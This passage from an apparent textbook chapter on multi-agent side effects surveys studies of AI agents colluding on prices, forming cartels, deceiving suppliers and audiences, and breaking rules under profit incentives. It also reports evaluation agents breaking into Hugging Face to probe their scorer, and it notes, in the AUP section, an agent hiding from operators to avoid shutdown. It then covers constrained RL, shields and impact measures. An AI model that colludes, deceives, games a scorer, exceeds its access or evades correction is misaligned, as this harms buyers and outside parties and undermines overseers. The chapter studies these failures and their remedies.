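In the trial-recruitment case, the people who deployed the agent would presumably object to what it did. They may not object when the harm falls on someone else, and pricing is the best-studied example of this.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a market with two firms that sell similar products and set a new price each period. If firm i charges pᵢ, it sells

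qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, up to a choice of currency. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. Solving these equations gives the following approximate values.

| Prices | Profit per firm | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 each | 94 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 each | 73 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41 and 20 | 84 |

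At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its own price. At 1.92, the firms earn as much as a single owner of both could. Either firm can gain for one period by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66, so high prices last only if a cut leads to retaliation. As in the corridor example, the outcome harms people whose interests neither agent's payoff includes. But here the agents gain from the joint outcome, so the people running them have no reason to look for a fault.

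*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn by themselves to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action and updates it from experience. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and they kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time before gradually returning to cooperation. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of firms.

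Sceptics doubted that collusion between pricing programs mattered in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Fish and colleagues avoided this training by giving each firm an already trained language model, GPT-4, and instructing it to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. In 42 runs of 300 periods each, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

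Part of the mechanism was the plans that each agent wrote for its next period, some of which warned against starting a price war. When the researchers went back to an early point in a run, replaced the agent's plans with such a warning and ran the simulation again, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

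A better reward is hard to specify here. For the firm, the reward is correct, because it measures profit and profit went up. A regulator might want to penalise the buyers' losses, but calculating them requires knowledge of demand that the agents in this experiment did not have. The losses also depend on both prices, since buyers can switch to the cheaper firm if only one charges too much. A cap on each firm's price would avoid that difficulty, as long as someone knew the competitive price and updated the cap when costs changed.

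Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. Andon Labs tests AI agents in a simulation where they manage a vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which the agent handles stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same busy street. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says that the agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed.

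The agreement would have hurt buyers, while breaking it hurt the other sellers and saved buyers a cent. A score based on money alone does not distinguish harm to buyers from harm to other sellers.

Andon Labs' reports suggest that misconduct depends on the model as well as the objective. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had, and that the company found no deception by it. Opus 4.8 also performed worse at the business. Some of the misconduct returned with Claude Fable 5. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and it was the only model to initiate price collusion in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

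These are a company's reports on its own simulation, with few runs, so small differences between models mean little. A rule against discussing prices with competitors would be easy to state and to check in the agents' emails, but it would not have stopped the agents in the Calvano and Fish studies, which sent no emails.

### Competition that rewards misconduct

In the pricing cases, the agents profit by competing less with each other. Competition can also do harm if dishonest competitors tend to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between them. Training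 then made the model more likely to produce messages like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

Another language model checked the messages for harmful content before and after training, and El and Zou had people validate these checks. With text feedback, the percentage of messages it flagged changed as follows.

| Type of content | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
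|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Disinformation about news | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the original model's output did not specify the material of a watch case, while the trained model's output described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

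El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger than it was. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain was trained without text feedback, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. The 6.3% gain in sales means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time.

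Deception and success did not always increase together. Llama's disinformation about news fell while its posts became more popular. When Qwen was trained without text feedback, its misrepresentation of products rose by more than half, but its pitches hardly won more often than before. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

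A better reward has a good chance of helping in this case. The program that flagged false claims could also have penalised them during training, since the product description was available for comparison. El and Zou point out that a company might not add this penalty because the public bears most of the harm from deception, and the company pays only if a court finds it liable. A company that adds the penalty while its rivals do not may also lose sales to them.

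Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured how badly a considerate agent can do against a selfish one. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins. If their claims total more than ten, each agent receives coins in proportion to its claim.

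The agents earn the most together if they are honest about their hands and give every coin to the agent that values coins more. This produces 100 points a round, or 50 per agent on average. If both agents always claim every coin, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. When Piche and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward, the agents averaged exactly 27.5. They told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The same training led to greedy play in all three of the researchers' games and across several families of language models.

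Changing the reward solved the problem, but only among agents that shared the change. When Piche and colleagues trained both agents on the sum of their rewards, the average rose to 49.9. When they paired one of these cooperative agents with a selfish one, the cooperative agent averaged 17.5 and the selfish one 50.6. A designer who controls every agent can therefore use the shared reward, but if they control only one, training it this way would leave it open to exploitation.

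Selfish agents developed inventive tactics when trained against a fixed partner. One agent, trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals when its reasoning effort was set to low.

Piche and colleagues had more success by changing the learning rule instead of each agent's reward. Their method, Advantage Alignment, encourages actions that also benefit the other agent when an agent's recent rounds have gone better than expected, and discourages them when those rounds have gone worse. The resulting agents averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to selfish agents, by 26.2 to 30.0. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method failed in all three attempts with a different language model, Olmo3 7B.

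### Deployed systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, but for pricing there is also evidence from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a finding by Assad, Clark and colleagues that where two stations made up a local market, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A test of the software at a single station would therefore have missed the effect. The rise in margins doesn't prove that the programs learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated ones did. Speed may be part of the explanation, since the same paper cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raises prices for all sellers even when only some of them have it.

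Piche and colleagues mention another real case, in which programs competed to download training data for language models from small code-hosting websites. Together they produced so much traffic that some sites went down. Nobody intended this, and one program downloading at the same rate might have done no noticeable damage. A reward for downloading data would not include that harm, but there is no account of how each program chose its actions, so the case shows a joint side effect more clearly than reward maximisation.

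In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This makes the incident primarily a case of pursuing the score, although the harm to an outside company was also a side effect. A better scoring rule would not obviously have prevented it, because agents can look for information about any scorer.

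### Prompt or agent?

A sceptic can object that many of these results reflect the prompt more than the agent. The researchers told the agents to put profit first, gave them targets they could not reach honestly and then counted violations. If the wording caused the behaviour, different wording should remove it.

There is good evidence that wording affects how agents behave. Fish and colleagues gave their pricing agents one of two instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion, but the first led to substantially higher prices. Li and colleagues had two scenarios in which an agent checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Agents committed violations in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, compared with 4.5%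 when it was for renewing a research grant.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the wording of a legal rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with the environmental certificate that the law required charged $5,200. When the prompt stated that the law "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. The fine only equalled the saving, so the added detail made breaking the law look cheaper. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

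But the wording cannot fully explain the behaviour, because models respond differently to the same wording. Across all the conditions in that experiment, compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Gemini 3 Flash was much more likely to break the law once it had details of the fine, but Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied every time. Likewise, the violation rates of 0% and 63% that Li and colleagues found came from identical scenarios.

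Agents also break rules without being pressured. Li and colleagues wrote each scenario in two versions, one that demanded the result ("we must ensure") and one that only described it as desirable. Of 473 pairs of runs, 109 had violations in both versions, 50 only under the demand and 30 only under the milder wording. Ling and colleagues compared agents that had only a performance target with agents whose user asked them to break a rule. With only the target, the models broke rules in 10% to 30% of cases. All eight models refused to break the portfolio limit when a user asked, but two of them broke it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit demand may trigger models' training to refuse harmful requests, while an incentive alone does not.

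The objection applies less to the experiments that involved training. Calvano's programs had no prompt. El and Zou compared the same models before and after training, so training for audience approval is the most likely cause of the change. Piche and colleagues produced greedy or cooperative agents in the same game by changing the reward. Although the trained language models were small and most of the audiences and opponents were simulated, these results show that a reward can produce misconduct that nobody explicitly asked for.

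The objection does give a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. Li and colleagues warn that theirs do not estimate how often deployed agents will misbehave, and an operator who writes clear rules and sets achievable targets should expect fewer violations. Even then, the operator may not control everything the agent reads. Okamoto and colleagues found that an agent that had been following a legal rule could break it after reading a manager's note authorising an exception.

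Agents may also behave worse in a test because they treat it as a game. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an account of Andon Labs' results, reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. The company's co-founder replied that models, unlike people playing a video game, may not reliably separate simulation from reality in a way that restrains them. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by placing their agent in an ordinary workplace chat, but still recorded more than 6,000 violations. In 96% of these, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it then broke.

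## Side effects as constraints or as a lower-priority objective

A purchasing agent has to minimize costs on the condition that it obeys the law. If the designer combines both into one reward, the agent will break the law whenever the saving outweighs the reward penalty for doing so. The designer can instead specify side effects such as lawbreaking separately, either as a limit or as an objective with its own rank. Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward ranks policies in this way outside degenerate cases, so these methods need their own algorithms.

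### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function as well as a reward function, and a limit d on the expected total cost. If J_R(π) is the expected task return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Suppose the warehouse manager sets a cost limit of d = 3 in the corridor example, and a single planner chooses both robots' routes. Sending both through the corridor (return 20, cost 6) exceeds the limit, while sending only one (return 19, cost 0) uses none of it. The planner can do better by sending both with probability p and only one otherwise, which gives an expected return of 19 + p and an expected cost of 6p. The limit allows p to be at most 1/2, so the best expected return is 19.5. To achieve this, robot A can take the corridor every day while robot B tosses a coin to choose between the corridor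 and the detour.

The usual solution method gives each unit of cost a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the choice is between 20 − 6λ and 19. Both robots take the corridor when λ is below 1/6, and one detours when λ is above 1/6. At exactly 1/6, the two options and every mixture of them tie, so no fixed weight makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. A designer who tunes the weight by hand will get a cost of either 6 or 0.

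Training can adjust the price instead. After each round, it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the measured cost and α is a step size. Start at λ = 0 with α = 0.02. Both robots take the corridor, the cost is 3 over the limit, and λ rises by 0.06 a round until it reaches 0.18. That is above 1/6, so one robot detours, the cost is now 3 under the limit, and λ drops back to 0.12. From then on it alternates between 0.12 and 0.18. The average cost is 3 and the average return is 19.5, which is exactly right. But whenever training stops, the robots are left with a policy that either breaks the limit or wastes the allowance.

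Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such methods do not always converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns this policy.

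Their remedy treats the multiplier as part of the state, so the agent learns what to do at every value of the multiplier, which keeps changing after deployment. In the warehouse, the multiplier would work like a running account of recent blockages that determines whether both robots may take the corridor today. They proved that the agent's behaviour then meets the limits in the long run, and that its average reward is within αB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between one step's constrained quantity and its limit. In the corridor B is 3, so the loss is at most 0.09. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

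For a single planner, the penalty weight λ at least gives the right value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, at the best λ, the maximum of the penalized objective equals the highest return that the limit allows. In the corridor at λ = 1/6, both options come to 19.5 once the λd term is included.

Even this can fail for teams. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves a similar result for cooperating agents, but the proof needs a convex set of policies, roughly one that includes any blend of two of its policies. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) warn in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* that when agents choose separately, the best policy under the best penalty weights can miss the constrained optimum. Suppose the manager also wants both robots to use the corridor equally often. They can average 19.5 by coordinating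 through a shared coin flip. If they randomise separately, each can enter with a probability of at most about 0.71, for a return of 19.41, yet the best penalty weights still give a value of 19.5.

A limit on average cost also allows high costs on some days. With d = 3, people are stuck on half of all days. To limit the cost of every run, the agent has to track how much of its allowance it has used. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver with a fixed budget for motorway tolls, whose state has to include the money left as well as the current city.

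### Constraints for several learning agents

When several agents learn at once, policy changes that would each be safe if the other agents stayed the same can be unsafe together. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) compares this to two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Its method, MACPO, updates the agents' policies one after another. All the agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits.

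1. Estimate how much each joint action would raise the team's return compared with the current policies, and how much each agent's own actions would raise its costs.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let each agent in turn choose a new policy that raises the team's return, taking into account the changes that earlier agents have made.
4. Restrict that choice to policies near the agent's current one whose estimated cost stays within the limit, after adding an allowance for the agent's own change and for the earlier agents' changes.

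The allowance in step 4 covers the error in the estimates, which grows as policies change. It equals the largest difference between the old and new policy in any state, multiplied by 4γ/(1 − γ)² and by the largest cost advantage. The largest cost advantage is the most that any single action raises or lowers the expected cost.

Gu and colleagues proved that under this procedure the team's return never falls and no policy breaks a limit. The proof assumes that the starting policy is already within the limits. The allowances are also so large that the agents could hardly change their policies. With γ = 0.99, the multiple is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average change instead of the largest one and uses linear approximations of the return and the costs, which means the strict guarantee no longer holds. If the resulting policy would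 break a limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

A simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses Lagrange multipliers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method needs less computing time on most of the difficult tasks but does not guarantee that agents will satisfy hard constraints.

Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts. The agents had to move the robot without hitting unsafe areas. Both methods quickly reduced unsafe behavior to almost zero, even when the starting policies were unsafe, while three standard methods largely violated the safety limits. The two safer methods gave up some reward, since neither earned more on any task than HAPPO, the strongest of the standard methods.

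Each cost in this framework depends only on the state and one agent's own action, the same restriction that made separate rewards fail in the corridor. The designer can penalize the robots one step later, when the state shows both inside, but then both receive the penalty regardless of which one should have waited.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) tested such shared constraints in *SafeDiSTL*. Their method sets the multiplier from the team's total cost but divides each increase in that cost among the agents according to how strongly their actions affected it. In one task, three agents must push a package to a goal without letting it touch any obstacle. The results with one obstacle were as follows.

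| Method | Reached the goal | No contact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (ignores the constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The older constrained methods did no better on the combined measure than a method that ignored the constraint. SafeDiSTL did much better, but its advantage shrank as the task got harder. With three obstacles, it succeeded safely in only 3.5% of runs, while MAPPO-Lagrangian did so in 2.2% and avoided contact slightly more often. In a traffic-control task, all three constrained methods largely kept the central district from overloading. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as the unconstrained method, MACPO 47.6% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5%.

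The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the cost, because SafeDiSTL also added a cost only when a violation was worse than any earlier one in the run, while the other methods added costs at every step. SafeDiSTL also needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the outcome. Zheng and colleagues say these calculations may be hard to obtain where objects often touch, and they have not yet tested the method on real robots.

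Other recent results show that meeting a strict limit remains difficult. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams in a learned simulator, which greatly reduces the number of trials in the real environment. In StarCraft battles with an added cost for casualties, their method had lower costs than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of task and limit, with the same number of trials for all three. But no method met a limit of zero casualties, and theirs met only 5 of the 12 limits above zero. Giving the cost more weight does not reliably solve this. When Shmueli and Shperberg weighted cost five times as heavily as reward in one task, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

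A limit on the final policy doesn't restrict harm during training either. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets agents post warnings on a shared board when they predict danger. On simulated tasks with speed limits, its best return within the limit was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. But its highest cost during training was 231, compared with 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, because the method is designed to allow early violations so that agents can explore. Those violations may be harmless in a simulator, but robots learning in a working warehouse would block people.

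### Rules that a shield enforces

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that could break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from formulas in temporal logic. For the corridor, the formula would be

□¬(a ∧ b)

where a and b mean that robot A and robot B are in the corridor, and □ means "always". The formula therefore rules out any moment at which both are inside.

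The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that building such a shield involves solving a two-player game against the environment. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

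Working backwards matters when a robot cannot stop at once. If robot A is in the corridor and robot B is approaching the entrance too fast to stop in time, neither robot is stuck yet, but they can no longer avoid getting stuck, so the shield has to slow robot B down earlier.

If the model covers everything that can happen, the rule holds at every step, in training and in use, whatever policy the agent has learned. The robots can keep their original rewards. Both still try to take the corridor, the shield diverts one, and the total is 19. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

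However, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model leaves out that a loaded robot brakes slowly, the shield will allow robot B to approach too fast. A shield also enforces only rules that a run can break at some definite moment. It can't enforce "deliver the shelf eventually", because there is always more time to deliver it, and two robots that never move satisfy the corridor formula. Nor can a shield weigh a rule against other goals. If a delivery were urgent enough to justify blocking the corridor for a minute, the designer would have to write that exception into the rule.

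A single central shield becomes impractical with many agents. If each robot can be in 100 places, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and ten robots have 10²⁰. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that the computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and proposes several smaller shields that each monitor only some of the agents at a time. In its experiments, both the central and the smaller shields kept agents safe during learning, and agents learned about as well as they did without a shield, but the smaller shields had to be divided up by hand. Later systems let shields split and merge as agents move.

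These smaller shields still monitor several robots together. Giving each robot its own shield is harder, because actions that are allowed individually may not be allowed together. The corridor formula allows A to enter alone and B to enter alone, so separate shields could let both enter at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier solution that puts the agents in order and lets each rely only on guarantees from agents before it. If A is guaranteed to enter only in even hours, B can safely enter in odd ones.

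The method in the 2026 paper instead searches for sets of individual rules that together imply the shared rule. The agents then learn which certified set brings the highest return. In the corridor, either "A never enters" or "B never enters" would be enough. If A's shelf were too tall for the corridor, the agents would learn to use the rule that keeps A out.

### Ranking objectives with slack

In a lexicographic MDP, the planner uses each lower-priority objective only to break ties between policies that are best on the higher-priority ones. If the task has the highest priority, there may be only one best policy, in which case avoiding side effects would not influence the choice. The designer can therefore allow slack δ, the largest loss of task return acceptable in exchange for fewer side effects.

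Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a standard way to apply slack, which is to filter the actions in each state. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected task return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for the task. The filter keeps an action a if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

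and the maximum is over all available actions a′. The planner then chooses among the remaining actions to minimise side effects.

The factor 1 − γ is there because the agent might lose the maximum allowed amount, η, at every step. The discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the total loss can never exceed δ.

This makes the filter very strict about losses that occur only once. In the corridor example, the detour reduces a robot's return by 1. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 1, the allowed loss per step is 0.05, so the filter rejects the detour. The designer would have to raise δ to 20, twice the reward for a delivery, for the filter to allow it. The filter would then also allow any other action that loses up to 1, at every step, and the user could no longer tell from the slack how much return the robot will give up on an ordinary trip.

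In the 2022 paper's method, the agent first collects feedback about side effects, either from a person or by exploring a simulator. It then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations where it has no feedback. Finally, it plans again, with the task as the first objective and the predicted penalty as the second. Because the two rewards are separate, an error in the learned penalty cannot corrupt the agent's description of its task.

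To choose the slack, the planner solves the task twice, once normally and once without any action that has a side effect. The difference in return is the estimated slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the smallest loss that avoids the side effect altogether, but the result does not hold under the filter. If a single detour lowers the return by 1, the estimate is δ = 1, yet the filter rejects the detour that this slack was meant to allow, while a planner that limited the total loss directly would accept it.

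They tested the method in two simulated settings, each with five maps of 15 by 15 squares. In one, an agent pushing a box could dirty rugs. In the other, a car could drive fast through puddles and splash pedestrians. Increasing the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimated value tended to reduce side effects, while performance on the task worsened only slightly. An agent that instead subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward performed poorly when the penalties were learned, however much feedback it had. With a perfect model of the side effects, it sometimes did about as well as the ideal agent, so the weighted sum may be more sensitive to errors in the penalty.

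If every route crosses a rug, the agent cannot avoid the side effect, however much slack it has. In that case the researchers set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost and aimed for the least damage. Feedback that rejected every action with a side effect then worked less well, because it did not distinguish mild from severe damage. The paper's second method instead lets a person try small changes to the surroundings, such as moving the rug, and keeps a change only if the agent can still do its task within a set loss. In the warehouse, the equivalent might be adding a second door.

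The learning method handles only a single agent and side effects that immediately follow a single action. It cannot handle a penalty for a sequence of actions unless the penalty can be split into penalties for the individual steps.

### Which objective should come first?

A limit on harm and a slack on the team's task return can lead to the same policy. If a planner can randomise and limits its total loss of task return directly, a slack of 0.5 gives the same even mixture as d = 3, with a return of 19.5 and a cost of 3. However, if no policy can meet the limit on harm, the problem has no solution. Some policy always satisfies the slack, because slack is measured from the best achievable task return, but it doesn't limit how much harm that policy does.

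Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first for three reasons. First, their method is for systems whose users care most about the task. Second, the objectives may have different units, such as minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug, and ranking them doesn't require converting one unit into the other. Third, putting the task first limits how much task performance the user can lose. If avoiding the rug made the trip ten times longer, the user might prefer to get some dirt on the rug.

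Task-first planning leaves some harm in place by design. With no slack, both robots take the corridor because that gives the highest task return, 20. With a slack of 0.5, people are still stuck half the time. Raising the joint penalty from 6 to 600 would not change either result, since the penalty only affects the choice among policies that the slack allows. The planner will also give up all the task return its slack allows for even a tiny reduction in side effects. It is essential to restrict the method, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do, to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

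Ranking safety first gives a good result in the corridor even without slack, but only because three of the four outcomes are exactly equal in safety. Those three block nobody, so the system chooses among them by task return and gets 19. If each trip carried an expected harm of 0.001, because a moving robot might bump into someone, staying parked would be safest, and a strict ranking would leave both shelves undelivered. Estimates from data almost never tie exactly, so a safety-first system needs either some slack or a level of harm that counts as safe enough, which brings back the limit d.

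The choice should also depend on who bears the harm. Someone who owns both the robot and the rug can reasonably decide how much delay a clean rug is worth. In the warehouse, the manager would set the slack, but other people would be stuck in the corridor. Task-first ranking would protect them only as far as the manager's chosen slack allows. When outsiders bear the harm, a limit that takes priority over the task is easier to defend, provided someone checks that the task is still possible. A designer can also combine the methods, for example with a shield against collisions, a limit on blocked corridors and a low-ranked objective to avoid scuffing floors.

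| Method | Guarantee | What the designer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with an adjustable price | In theory, average cost meets the limit in the long run if the price keeps adjusting | A measurable cost and an acceptable average | Harm during training; a final policy over the limit; agents that give up the task when the price is too high |
| MACPO | In theory, every update stays within the limits; the practical version only approximates this | A cost and a limit for each agent | Little or no task success under some shared constraints |
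| Shield | The rule holds at every step if the model is right | The exact rule, and a model of which actions could break it | Events missing from the model; too many joint states; agents that stay safe by doing nothing |
| Task first, with slack | Task return falls by at most δ | The penalty for each side effect, a model for planning and an acceptable loss | Any harm that would cost more than δ to avoid remains; the per-step filter rejects cheap one-off detours |
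| Safety first | The least harm achievable, according to the model | Every harm that matters, and when a policy is safe enough | The task stays undone if inaction is even slightly safer |

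## Measuring what one agent's policy does to others

An impact measure penalizes a policy for how much it changes the world, or what remains possible in it, compared with a baseline, such as the world had the agent done nothing. Unlike most of the methods in the last section, it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which effects are bad. The best-known measures are based on what the agent itself could still do afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer do anything that requires the vase, so it is penalized even if nobody specified that vases matter.

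### Three penalties

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a side-effect penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability looks at every state instead. Let R(x; y) be 0 if the agent cannot get from state x to state y, and otherwise a number up to 1 that shrinks as the journey gets longer. The deviation of the actual state s from the baseline s′ is

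(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum covers all |S| states y.

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states if we ignore the robot's position and the length of its journeys. The robot can reach all eight from the untouched room. Once it breaks a vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. A second broken vase raises the deviation to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. The measure distinguishes small damage from large, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before.

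Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers goals instead of states. In the version by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could earn on that reward after taking action a in state s. It then compares every action with ∅, doing nothing:

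R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. If the robot does nothing, it could later earn 10 on one and 6 on the other. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could later earn 4 and 7. The changes, 6 and 1, add up to 7. The divisor is 16, so the penalty is about 0.29 with λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments.

The penalty counts the gain from 6 to 7 as well as the loss. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately. If a robot's model predicts that its operators are about to switch it off for correction, hiding from them would increase the reward it could earn later, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

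In a small test where the agent could irreversibly wedge a crate in a corner, five random rewards were enough to protect the right thing. This is surprising because a designer would need an enormous number of them if the ability to achieve one goal had nothing to do with the ability to achieve another.

The future-tasks method starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus for remaining able to do a second, unknown task. If actions have certain outcomes, the bonus is

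β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

where F(i) is the probability of task i, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach its goal, and D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it has not. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1, and suppose two future tasks are equally likely: putting flowers in a vase three steps away, and fetching a chair two steps away. Finishing with the vase intact brings a bonus of about 0.77. With the vase broken the bonus is about 0.41, so the robot should accept a detour that costs up to 0.36.

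### Compared with what?

These penalties become harder to define when the world also changes by itself, or because of other people.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent pays for changes that others make, and may block them |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now had the agent never acted | The agent may undo its own useful work |
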